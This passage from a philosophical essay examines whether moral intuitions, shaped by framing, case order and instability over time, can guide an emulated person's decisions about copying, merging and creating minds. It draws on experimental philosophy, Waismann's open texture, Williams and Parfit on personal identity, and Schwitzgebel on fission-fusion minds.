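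The pooled figure also covers a narrower range of moral judgments than the paper's title suggests. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants with different numbers or a different catastrophe. About 85 per cent of these effects therefore involve one kind of choice, between a certain outcome and a gamble. An emulated person will face many such choices, but the figure is little help in predicting how wording would affect her view of whether deleting a copy is a killing.

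### How many verdicts survive a change of wording

A framing effect can be real but too weak to make moral intuition useless. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that its importance depends on how likely a person would be to reach a different verdict under a different frame. She counts the order of cases as a frame. In one of her examples, a man sells a car after lying about a defect, and participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 per cent judged lying to the friend worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this difference that a randomly chosen participant had a 22 per cent chance of being swayed by the order and a 78 per cent chance of giving the same verdict either way.

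She repeated the subtraction for the other studies she could find. In those that found an effect, an average of about 80 per cent of verdicts would have stayed the same. She was inclined to think this was good enough to justify some initial trust in intuition. She was answering the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had given a 45 per cent chance of error as a clear example of too much.

The subtraction is flawed, however, because a difference between two groups does not tell us how likely a given person is to change her mind, as McDonald and colleagues point out. Suppose 60 per cent of people approve of an act with one wording and 40 per cent with the other. Perhaps 20 per cent of people switch from approval to disapproval and the rest keep their view. But the figures would be the same if all 60 per cent who approve switched to disapproval and all 40 per cent who disapprove switched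 to approval, in which case nobody would have a stable view. The 20-point difference is therefore the smallest share of people who could have switched, and Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is the largest share whose views could have been stable.

People can certainly move in opposite directions. One study in Demaree-Cotton's table asked whether an agent must shoot one captive to save the others, and the agent was either "you" or a man called Jim. The "Jim" version raised agreement among non-philosophers from 19 to 53 per cent and lowered it among philosophers from 36 to 9. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall figures would have been about 28 and 31 per cent, and it would have looked as though almost nothing had happened. (Later researchers failed to find this particular effect, so it illustrates the arithmetic better than the psychology.)

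To find out how many individuals switch, researchers must show each person both wordings. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles that did so. The pooled effect was d = 0.67, but this version of d divides by the spread of individual changes, so it isn't comparable with 0.50. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. They describe all earlier work as between-subjects, which the 19 articles contradict, though they are right that within-subjects studies are scarce. In this design, a participant who recognises the second version may repeat her first answer to look consistent, which would hide some of the instability.

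Even if the 80 per cent figure were exactly right, it would only measure how often people agree with themselves. People can be consistently wrong, for example by condemning a harmless act however it is worded.

### The same dilemma a week later

People can change their answer to a moral dilemma even when the case stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas, each about whether someone should cause one death so that five others can live. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they answered the same six dilemmas in the same order, with only the characters' names changed to make the cases harder to recognise.

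The correlation between the two sets of ratings was .66, where 1 would mean that the first week's ratings predicted the second week's perfectly and 0 that they didn't predict them at all. An earlier study by other researchers found the same correlation. On an average dilemma, 49 per cent of participants changed their rating, typically by about two points. Many of those changes were only of degree, but 14 per cent of participants crossed the midpoint, going from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The average reversal covered three and a half points on a scale that spans six, so these participants were not just wavering near the middle.

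The reversals give a minimum rate of error, because when two verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances conflict, at least one must be wrong. Each case has two verdicts, so if 14 per cent of cases are reversed, at least 7 per cent of all verdicts are wrong.

That 7 per cent is a floor, and it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of how often people get these dilemmas wrong. It assumes that everyone who gave the same verdict twice was right both times. Let *w* be the share of those people who were wrong both times. The average error is then

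0.14 × ½ + 0.86 × *w* = 0.07 + 0.86*w*.

The error rate is 7 per cent if *w*, the share of steady participants who were wrong both times, is 0, and about 33 per cent if *w* is 30 per cent. Retesting can't measure *w*. The minimum rises to about 12.5 per cent if "neither" conflicts with both of the other verdicts, because another 11 per cent of participants moved to or from the midpoint.

However, the floor on errors applies to the answers people gave, which may not be what they think. Some participants may have misread a case or clicked carelessly, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that such mistakes could account for part of the result. An answer can also be wrong only if there is a standard to judge it by, whether moral facts or the person's own idealised values. If a participant's values don't settle the dilemma, neither answer was an error, though the participant would have been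 wrong to be confident in either.

Changing a verdict for a good reason is no fault, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants back for a third round to see whether the new verdicts lasted, as one would expect if reflection had produced them. The odds that a participant would reverse a verdict in the third round were about five times as high if they had already reversed it between the first two. Only 16 per cent of participants reported that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness predicted reversals weakly or not at all.

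Most reversals seem to come from people in general rather than from a few fickle people, so declining to copy those few would probably not solve the problem. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing on each of six dilemmas, independently, about 40 per cent of people would get through all six without a reversal. The actual figure was 46 per cent, so some people may be a little steadier than others.

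*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that researchers who model people's moral preferences, to constrain what AI systems aim at, almost always survey them only once. A model built that way may record a passing mood as a value. Copying a person's brain instead of surveying them would not solve this, because whatever makes the person waver would be copied too.

### Whether philosophers do better

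Philosophers sometimes defend their use of thought experiments by arguing that trained judgment resists the influences that sway other people. Researchers can test this claim, known as the expertise defence, by giving philosophers the same cases they give to other people.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 similarly educated people from other fields. They chose famous cases to give the philosophers every chance to anticipate the manipulation. Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

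On disease-type problems, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording described people dying, and 32 per cent when it described people being saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. By the usual conversion, the philosophers' gap corresponds to a d of about 1.1, twice the average McDonald and colleagues found before any correction.

The order of the cases also affected the verdicts. Participants rated the trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. Diverting the trolley with the switch had an average rating of 3.2, on the good side, when it came first, but 4.2, on the bad side, when it came after a case of pushing someone off a footbridge or dropping someone through a trapdoor. People who had just condemned one killing seem to have judged the next more harshly to be consistent. The share of participants who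 rated the switch and the push as equally bad was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when the push came first.

Philosophers were no less prone to these effects than the other participants. Being familiar with the problems, claiming expertise on them, or reporting a stable opinion before the experiment didn't help either. Professors specialising in ethics showed a larger order effect than other philosophers, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent, but the effects were just as large. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say this surprised them, and they are still inclined to think enough expertise would make a difference.

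One objection is that the philosophers were responding sensibly to the words. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the certain programme better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect whenever they appeared. But when participants had already answered one problem, their answers to the next shifted towards those given for the opposite wording, as if the first problem had anchored them. Experts on framing would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact. Mandel's reading may explain part of the pooled effect in the general public, but it doesn't explain the philosophers' answers well.

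The evidence is mixed on whether the cases people have just considered also affect the general principles they endorse. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. With one order 62 per cent endorsed it, and with the other 46 per cent did. In the larger 2015 study this effect did not reappear, and the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. Philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming people face to face, did vary with the cases they had just read. One can't conclude much from this, except that a principle somebody adopts just after considering a case may not be independent of that case.

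Later results are slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, a man can shout to draw a shark away from five swimmers and into the path of a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make a noise "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording clearly affected laypeople but had no significant effect on philosophers. Across all five scenarios, however, framing affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Only the disease problem clearly affected the philosophers.

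In an online discussion of these results, Schwitzgebel asked whether the philosophers' advantages would survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Wiegmann answered that their advantage on the disease problem would, but the one on the shark would not. Horvath and Wiegmann say the advantages offer little comfort, since nobody can tell by reflection alone where philosophers will have one. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports another experiment, in which adding options that should make no difference made people more willing to push the heavy person in front of the train. Horvath and Wiegmann count this among the effects that researchers have also found in moral philosophers.

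Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, concludes that the intuitive expertise the defence needs is largely a myth. He recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts on cases, even when the intuition is strong. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, is more hopeful. He argues that expertise with thought experiments shows only when people consider them in the proper context, which a questionnaire may not provide. He could be right, since a philosopher writing a paper spends months on a case and answers critics. But then the expertise depends on that time and criticism at least as much as on the philosopher, and an emulated person would need to keep both to have it.

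### Does strangeness cause the instability?

If wording and order change moral verdicts because the test cases are so odd, people can mostly trust their everyday judgments, but an emulated person deciding about copies and galaxies has strong reason to doubt hers. If verdicts on ordinary cases are just as unstable, she is no worse off than anyone else in this respect.

The philosopher Edouard Machery holds the first view. In his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he argues that philosophers' cases tend to share certain "disturbing characteristics" that make judgments about them unreliable. The cases are unusual, so people have little practice with them. They separate features that normally go together. In the footbridge case, for example, a violent killing leads to the better result. And their vivid but irrelevant details get mixed up with the feature the philosopher is studying.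 The idle copy case has all three characteristics.

Demaree-Cotton defends moral intuition, but her argument gives further reasons to expect unreliable judgments in situations without precedent. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes, are personally involved, or face extreme rather than middling options. She notes that the moral experiments mostly use dilemmas far out of the ordinary, where attitudes are likely to be weak, and infers that everyday moral judgments, such as those about lying and stealing, are steadier than the experiments suggest. By the same reasoning, framing is more likely to sway someone who has no settled attitude to the matter being judged, such as the deletion of copies.

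Critics ask where the odd cases begin. Horvath explains that experimental philosophers narrowed their challenge to "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish" cases because challenging all judgments about cases would have undermined ordinary ones too, and perhaps the principles behind the challenge itself. They then had to separate the esoteric from the ordinary without being arbitrary. Greene has the same difficulty with "unfamiliar". Horvath suggests that they could identify the suspect judgments by how philosophers use them, for instance to show what is or isn't possible. That may be enough for an argument about philosophical method, but it doesn't help the emulated person, who has to act on her verdict.

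Another reply is that there is little instability to explain. In papers from 2019 and 2021, the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable, both between demographic groups and between situations. Stephen Stich and Machery answered that he had given a seriously misleading picture of the research on differences between groups. Their dispute matters for choosing whom to copy, because if verdicts vary with culture, a copy's verdicts will depend on the culture of the person copied. But differences between cultures don't show whether each person's verdicts are stable, since people in two cultures could disagree consistently, or agree on average while each person's verdicts change.

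The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how steady a single person's moral judgments are. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, separates two kinds of effect that psychologists used to group together. Priming effects are supposed to come from cues that people hardly notice, such as a smell in the room, and much of the evidence for them has collapsed. McDonald and colleagues likewise cite a pooled analysis in which disgust affected moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed. Framing effects, which come from how a case is worded, have held up. Moral verdicts probably don't shift with every smell, then, but the wording of a memo could still change the emulated person's verdict.

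Knobe's argument leaves open whether judgments about strange cases are less stable than judgments about ordinary ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong roughly compared their retest correlation of .66 for trolley-style dilemmas with published figures for questionnaires about everyday morality, such as how much people value fairness, loyalty or obedience to authority. Correlations for one widely used questionnaire ranged from .68 to .82 in one study, and a similar set ranged from .46 to .75 in another. Those for older interviews and tests of moral reasoning ranged from .44 to .72. The trolley-style dilemmas fell in the middle of these figures.

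The comparison is loose, since the studies used different scales and different delays. It may even favor the questionnaires, because a questionnaire score averages answers to several items, which evens out chance variation, while each dilemma was a single item. So these results don't suggest that people are less consistent about bizarre life-and-death cases than about ordinary questions.

Wording and order also affect verdicts about mundane situations. Order changed 22 per cent of the comparisons for scenarios such as selling a defective car to a friend. McDonald and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.51 for scenarios with lives at stake and 0.43 for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

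Moral verdicts on strange cases can be stable. Pushing a man off a footbridge is at least as bizarre as diverting a trolley with a switch, but verdicts on the push change much less with the order of the cases. In one study that Demaree-Cotton lists, 46 per cent of participants found the push acceptable in one order and 48 per cent in the other, while approval of the switch fell from 94 to 78 per cent when the footbridge came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the same contrast, with an order effect of d = 0.62 for the switch and 0.18 for the push.

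Machery's explanation therefore looks incomplete. A better one is that verdicts change when a person feels pulled both ways and neither pull is clearly stronger, which can happen with a familiar case as well as a strange one. People feel horror at pushing the man whatever the order of the questions. Most people have no such feeling about the switch, so the previous case can change their verdict.

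This predicts that an emulated person's moral judgments would be steadier in some cases than in others. If someone proposes torturing a thousand copies for fun, her refusal should be as steady as her refusal to torture anyone else, even though the case has no precedent. Her feelings about the idle copy already conflict, so the wording of the question could settle her verdict. Judgments about unprecedented cases may be unstable more often than judgments about everyday ones because custom has not yet settled the conflicts they raise. This is conjecture, since none of these experiments asked anyone about copied minds or the division of a galaxy, and even the footbridge case involves only familiar things.

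Even if people gave a stable verdict on an unfamiliar case, that would not show the verdict was correct. If Greene is right to distrust the horror people feel at pushing the man, then the most stable judgment about trolley cases, that pushing him is wrong, is also the one most likely to be mistaken.

### From a questionnaire to a real choice

Participants in these studies typically spent about a minute on each case, and their answers had no consequences. In the retest study they earned a dollar a round. Someone about to delete a real copy would have more reason to concentrate and could take much longer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite critics who think participants don't take such tasks as seriously as they would real decisions. If the critics are right, real moral judgment is more stable than the surveys indicate, though nobody knows by how much.

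People may also judge differently in real situations. When a reader asked Horvath and Wiegmann whether answers to short written dilemmas match what people would do, Wiegmann pointed to virtual reality experiments in which people were surprisingly more willing to sacrifice someone than they were on paper. Another philosopher in the discussion warned against treating behaviour as the true measure of moral judgment, because people often fail to do what they believe is right. An emulated person could hold stable moral beliefs but act on them erratically, which a questionnaire would not detect.

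Moral judgment could also be less reliable in real life than in the surveys. Experimenters usually vary one thing at a time, while a real decision comes with a particular wording, a history of earlier decisions, a mood, and advisers who may have chosen the wording on purpose. Demaree-Cotton considers whether several frames together would sway a larger share of verdicts than one does, and says nobody had tested this. If each of three frames independently determined 20 per cent of verdicts, about half (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49) would depend on at least one of them. Frames may overlap or cancel out, so this figure only illustrates how fast the problem could grow.

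People can try to keep their moral verdicts stable by sticking to what they decided before. In ordinary life this works well enough, because other people hold them to their decisions and they face the consequences of a bad precedent. But order effects come from something very like a wish for consistency, in which people judge one case and then bring the next into line with it. An emulated person whose first ruling on copies concerned a cruel deletion might forbid harmless deletions for centuries, while one who started with a harmless deletion might go on to permit cruel ones. Both would be consistent, but their rulings would depend on which case they judged first.

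An emulated person could test her own answers in a way that the participants in these experiments can't. A human who sees both wordings remembers the first when she reads the second, and if she waits a week between them, she has had a week of new experiences. An emulated person could save her state, answer the question in one wording, and then start again from the saved state with the other. After a few hundred trials with different wordings and orders, she would know how much each one changed her answer, which a between-subjects experiment can't measure for an individual. But each trial would create another short-lived copy, so if she were testing her view about deleting copies, she would have to decide whether that was acceptable before she began. And if the trials split evenly, she would learn that her answer was unstable but not which answer to give.

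## Where concepts give no answer about copied, split and merged minds

When an emulated person asks whether deleting a copy would kill someone, her verdicts may split evenly between yes and no because the question has no answer. People have only applied the word "kill" to beings with one body and one stream of memory, so it may have no settled use in her case.

### Words made for the cases that came up

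The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this possibility in 1945 and called it open texture. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, because neither past usage nor any fact about the object settles the matter. In Waismann's example, someone sees a cat in the next room, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Nobody has a rule for deciding which, because cats have never done such things.

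Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can remove the vagueness of "tall" by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, but they can't remove open texture in advance, because they don't know what the next surprise will be. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when something everyone took for granted stops being true. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now one woman can produce the egg, another carry the child and a third bring it up, and there is no point in asking which of them is the "real" mother.

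Wittgenstein writes in section 142 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that it is clear beforehand how to use a word only in normal cases, and that the more abnormal the case, the more doubtful the word's use becomes. Shopkeepers price cheese by weighing it, and the practice would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. The scales would still give a reading, but nobody would have a reason to charge by it. Counting voters in an election might become pointless in the same way if voters could be copied.

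In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami says that Waismann had seen drafts of the *Investigations*, and he prefers Wittgenstein's treatment to Waismann's. One of his complaints is that Waismann does not properly separate what a word's meaning leaves open from what people merely fail to know. An emulated person needs that distinction because she can investigate something she doesn't know, but if nobody has made a rule, she can't find one by investigating.

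In 1972 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine applied this kind of doubt to persons. He wrote that asking what sameness of person requires "under unprecedented circumstances" assumes that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, quotes the remark and replies that it might be fair if people had no reactions to such cases, but they have strong ones. He imagines a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people are sure that this is a fast way to travel, and others are sure that the traveller dies. Parfit thinks these are beliefs about ourselves, not about our words. People do have these beliefs, but a strong belief about a case doesn't show that the case has a right answer, and Parfit himself argues that some of these beliefs are false.

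Neuroscientists might one day discover whether a copy is the same person as the original, if "same person" works the way many philosophers think "gold" does. On their view, "gold" has always referred to whatever has gold's underlying nature, so chemists could discover which samples were gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, for example, while biologists group them with oranges. Courts, banks, families and election officials all use the idea of a person, and a discovery about brains is unlikely to suit all their purposes.

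### One operation, two descriptions

In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) describes one operation in two ways and gets opposite verdicts. In the first version, a machine reads the information out of the brains of two people, A and B, and writes each person's information into the other's brain. Afterwards, one of the two resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Before the operation, the experimenter asks A and B to choose selfishly which person should get which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person with B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim has A's memories and complains that this is what he tried to avoid. It seems that A and B have swapped bodies and that A made the right choice.

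In the second version, a captor tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, then that you will have forgotten everything else too, and finally that you will have false memories copied from another living person's brain. Williams thinks that none of these additions should make you less afraid, since people can go mad, believe they are George IV and still feel pain. But the captor has only described what happens to A's old body in the first version, where A had good reason to treat that body's future as someone else's rather than dread it.

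Williams considers whether the second version is unfair because the captor keeps saying "you". He replies that he can follow the captor's story at every step, and that a person can be hurt in any mental state that doesn't rule out pain altogether. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) suggests that the fear may also arise because the second version leaves out the person in the other body, so the listener identifies with the only candidate left. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, describes the contrast as one of viewpoint. People who imagine the operation happening to themselves tend to judge that the person follows the body, while those who imagine it from outside tend to judge that the person follows the memories.

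This differs from an ordinary framing effect like the one in the disease problem. Someone who realises that both wordings describe the same programme can disregard the difference in wording and give the same answer to both. But a reader of Williams can know that both descriptions fit the same operation and still find both verdicts convincing. Williams calls the question "totally mysterious" at that point.

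When asked in general terms, most people seem to think that a person's survival depends on their memories. Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that the wording of the question affected the answers, as Williams expected. Open questions about what survival requires tended to produce answers about psychology, and people largely kept to those answers even after considering a concrete case that pulled the other way. In another case, surgeons moved a man's brain into a new body, and participants judged that he was still the same man if his memories survived but not if the surgeons erased them. Nichols and Bruno conclude that this gives some support to the view that psychological characteristics are critical. But the participants may not all have been answering the same question, because someone can believe that a man with no memories is the same individual and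 also that "he isn't the same person any more".

Philosophers are more doubtful about uploading. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a little over half of the academic philosophers surveyed said that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill her, and a little over a quarter said she would survive. This can be consistent with what Nichols and Bruno found, since a philosopher can think that memories are what matters and still doubt that software experiences anything. But if the majority is right, a person who volunteers for copying dies, and the copy is someone else who has her values and debts.

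### Split on Monday, merged on Wednesday

Minds that can divide and later rejoin create more trouble than copies that stay apart. In *How robots and monsters might break* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that every familiar moral system assumes a community of stable, separate individuals with roughly equal capacities. He calls a being that divides and merges at will a "fission-fusion monster". In a draft, *Strange Intelligence* (2026), he argues that such beings are a particular problem for theories based on individual rights, which need countable persons.

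Suppose an emulated person splits into 1,000 copies on Monday, the day before a local election. Each remembers her life up to that moment, and none has a better claim than the others to be the original. They spend Tuesday doing different things. On Wednesday they merge into one person who remembers all 1,000 Tuesdays.

If every copy of a person may vote, anyone with enough computers can decide an election by making copies. If 1,000 copies share one vote, the town denies a proper vote to 1,000 thinking adults who have to obey its laws. *New in Draft*, an excerpt that Schwitzgebel posted from his paper, considers some remedies. The town could make new copies wait seven years for the vote, as immigrants often wait to apply for citizenship. That would stop people from gaining votes by splitting the day before an election, but a large group of copies could still swing elections after the wait.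 The town could instead limit everyone to one split a year, but the population could still double every year and grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

The town can make progress by asking what votes are for. One purpose is to pool the judgments of many people. Copies that separated yesterday would add little, since they share the same blind spots. Another purpose is to protect those who must live with the result, and after the copies merge on Wednesday, only one person will have to. Both purposes support giving her one vote, so the town need not decide how many people she was on Tuesday. But the two purposes support different answers if the copies stay apart. After ten years with different jobs and families, each copy has her own interests to protect, even if they all still make many of the same mistakes. The electoral clerk also has to decide on Tuesday, before anyone knows whether the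 copies will keep their promise to merge.

When a person is copied, her debts and savings are easier to deal with than her relationships. If she owed a bank £50,000, the law could treat the copies like business partners, each of whom owes the whole debt, though the bank can collect it only once. No one would have to identify the original. Her savings could be divided. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI called Shriya who duplicates herself once, and he thinks half her money should probably go to the duplicate. But Shriya also has a partner, and by copying herself she seems to have entered a polyamorous relationship, whether or not her partner wanted one.

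Suppose that copy 417 robs a shop on Tuesday afternoon. Before the merger, the police can arrest her and leave the others alone. After it, they can only arrest a woman who remembers committing the robbery but also has the memories of 999 copies who did nothing wrong. If the court lets her go, merging becomes a way to escape punishment. If it sends her to prison, it punishes someone who is mostly continuous with the innocent copies.

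Sebo (2022), in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on minds that share thoughts or parts, distinguishes blame from accountability. He imagines someone whose "night-self" gets drunk and cheats on a partner, which horrifies the "day-self" the next morning. The day-self is not to blame but may still have to apologise and make amends, as a new president may have to apologise for what an earlier one did in the nation's name. On this view, the merged woman should repay the shop in full, although the case for prison is weaker. The other copies have less reason to feel innocent than ordinary bystanders do. They were the same person as the robber on Monday, so they have to ask whether they would have done the same in her place. If she planned the robbery on Monday, before the split, every copy remembers planning it, and the court doesn't have to puzzle over who formed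 the intention.

Whether the merger kills anyone is harder to settle. Parfit imagines that he can divide his mind by raising an eyebrow. In a physics exam, he spends ten minutes working on two calculations, with neither half of his mind aware of the other's thoughts, then reunites his mind and remembers doing both. If the division created two new people, the exam involved three people, two of whom lived for only ten minutes. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. A day apart is longer than ten minutes, but if nobody died in the exam, it is hard to see why 999 or 1,000 people should die on Wednesday.

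Yet a copy can change a lot in one day. Suppose copy 612 fell in love on Tuesday. The merged woman will remember it, but she will also remember 999 Tuesdays on which she did not fall in love. If merging averages out the differences, the love will disappear. Copy 612 may then refuse to merge, and forcing her would look much more like killing. How much she fears merging may also depend on how someone describes it to her. They could say that she will rejoin the others and remember everything they did, or that her process will stop at noon and another mind will receive her memories. Both descriptions could be accurate, as in Williams's case.

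In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel suggests that death might come in degrees for minds that can be copied. Losing a copy would be more like a death the more she differed from whoever survived her. He also gives a reason to doubt that difference is all that matters. If two copies lived apart for twenty years in nearly identical ways, the death of one might still be much like an ordinary death, because her spouse loved her in particular. He concludes that people would need new words, concepts and customs.

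### Unknown, missing or still to be made

One explanation of why the merger is a hard case is that there is an answer but nobody knows it. Some philosophers believe that a person is something separate from her brain and experiences, such as a soul. If they are right, there is a fact about how many people existed on Tuesday and how many survived Wednesday, whatever anyone decides to call them. If the emulated person thinks there is a probability *p* that the merger kills 999 people, the expected number of deaths is 999*p*. Even at 1 per cent that is about ten deaths, far too many to accept for the sake of convenience. She should look for evidence before merging, though it is hard to imagine what would count, because the merged woman would feel fine and remember everything whether or not 999 people had died.

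Parfit's own explanation is that there is no answer to find, because a person's identity consists only in more particular facts about her brain and mind. When someone objects that the exam really involved two people sharing a body, he replies that this is just another way of describing the same outcome. An emulated person who agrees with him has no use for *p*, because there is no further fact whose probability it could be, and waiting for evidence would waste her time. She should base her decision on which memories and plans will survive the merger and whether any copy is afraid of it.

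This advice works only if her values are about those particular facts. If she cares a great deal about copy 612's new love and not at all about whether "death" is the right word, her values can give a determinate answer even though the word does not. But if she cares about not killing, and her concept of killing doesn't settle whether this case counts, her values give no answer either.

Williams would not accept that nothing is left to ask. He rejects the suggestion that his case is borderline because it gives the person involved nothing to feel. If you hear that there is no fact about whether tomorrow's pain will be yours, he argues, you can't respond by being half afraid, since you will either fully feel the pain or not feel it at all. This objection is forceful when you imagine being that person, but it shows only that people cannot easily adopt an attitude that fits an indeterminate future.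 Human fear developed among people who always had one future each, so it may have no form that suits such a case.

On a third view, the answer is up to us. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers facing a new case can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Voting rights for copies seem to be a case of this kind, since nobody supposes that electoral law already contains a hidden answer about fission.

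Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, cautiously extend the idea from words to morality. They incline towards moral realism and worry that strange minds could destabilise ethics. They compare moral intuition with people's everyday sense of physics, which is excellent for throwing stones and useless for very small or very fast things. Physicists have a good theory to correct that sense, but moral philosophers may never have one for moral intuition, because they test their theories against the same intuitions that are in doubt. People might therefore get the moral facts about such minds badly wrong.

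Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest, as a partial solution, that perhaps an act is right if people who considered it carefully enough would tend to judge it right. A society could then help determine the moral facts by shaping how its members react. Two societies might give fission-fusion minds different rights, and both arrangements might be legitimate. But Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that no society could make it acceptable to create large numbers of humanlike minds and torture them for trivial reasons. A parliament also cannot make it true by law that a copy feels no pain, although it can decide whether she counts as a separate taxpayer.

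If the answer is ours to decide, someone needs the authority to decide it. The emulated person should not write the rule about her own copies, since she would benefit from it. An election can't settle how many votes copies should get either, because its result would depend on how many votes they had in it. People would have to agree on a rule before anyone had split, while it was still clear how many voters there were.

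The three views also differ on the value of delay. Waiting for an answer raises the stakes, even though it seems prudent. The copies grow more different every day, so the longer they stay apart while someone investigates whether merging kills, the more there is to lose by merging them. If the emulated person is unsure which view is right, she would do better to settle the terms before she splits. She could agree in advance that the copies will merge within a day and that any copy may refuse. Those terms would protect her fairly well against the possibility that merging kills, and she would give up little if it does not.

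### The case against outlandish examples

Some philosophers think we shouldn't draw conclusions from stories like this one. Kathleen Wilkes, in her 1988 book *Real People*, argued that science-fiction cases about personal identity leave out too much of the background. If people could divide like amoebas, marriage, property, promises and punishment would all be different, and readers can't tell what they would think about such a case without knowing how. She recommended studying real cases that already strain the idea of a person. The voting example partly supports her argument, because the right answer about the vote depends on whether the copies stay together, and the answer about killing depends on how merging works.

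In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), Jakob Elster distinguishes two objections to testing moral principles with such cases. The first is that moral principles are meant to guide people in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if they fail in a very different one. The second is the doubt that Greene and Machery share about intuitions in unfamiliar cases. Even Parfit, who relied on teletransporters and divided minds, agrees in *A Response* (1987) with some of the objections that the philosopher Grant Gillett had raised to bizarre examples.

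Parfit also discusses real cases. Surgeons had treated some patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In Parfit's simplified version of what psychologists then found, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and reads a question about which colour he can see. He writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. One patient complained that when he embraced his wife, his left hand sometimes pushed her away. Sebo mentions conjoined twins whose brains are connected and who report seeing through each other's eyes. No human being has split into many people and merged again, but these cases already put some strain on the assumption that each body has exactly one mind.

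If emulated people come to exist, much of the case against thought experiments will no longer apply. Critics could not say that a moral principle need not cover such people because it was meant for the actual world. People could also examine the details that thought experiments leave out, such as the merging procedure, the electoral law and the contract between the copies. The doubt about intuitions would remain and become more serious, because a copy who is due to merge has to decide whether to go ahead, whereas a philosopher who distrusts her reaction to a strange example can leave it out of her paper.

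The imaginary cases are still useful before then because they show which assumptions a rule depends on. From the example above, the designers of an electoral register for emulated people could learn, before an election fails, that the register must record when each voter last split. Schwitzgebel doubts that societies will prepare so well, and expects them to go through "a history of regrettable mistakes" before they have good policies for minds like these.

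## Where convincing principles conflict over creating new minds

Even if a society agreed on how to count minds that copy themselves and merge, an emulated person with many idle computers would still have to decide how many new minds to start and how good to make their lives. Most people have definite views about such choices, but those views contradict one another. A perfect copy of a human brain would contain the same contradictions, so the emulated person could not follow all of her views.

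### From ten billion good lives to five trillion poor ones

Parfit gave the best-known demonstration in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, by comparing imaginary populations whose members have different levels of welfare. In the version below, 100 is a wonderful life, 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average |
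|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 10 | 1,100 billion | 55 |
| B | 20 billion at 60 | 1,200 billion | 60 |

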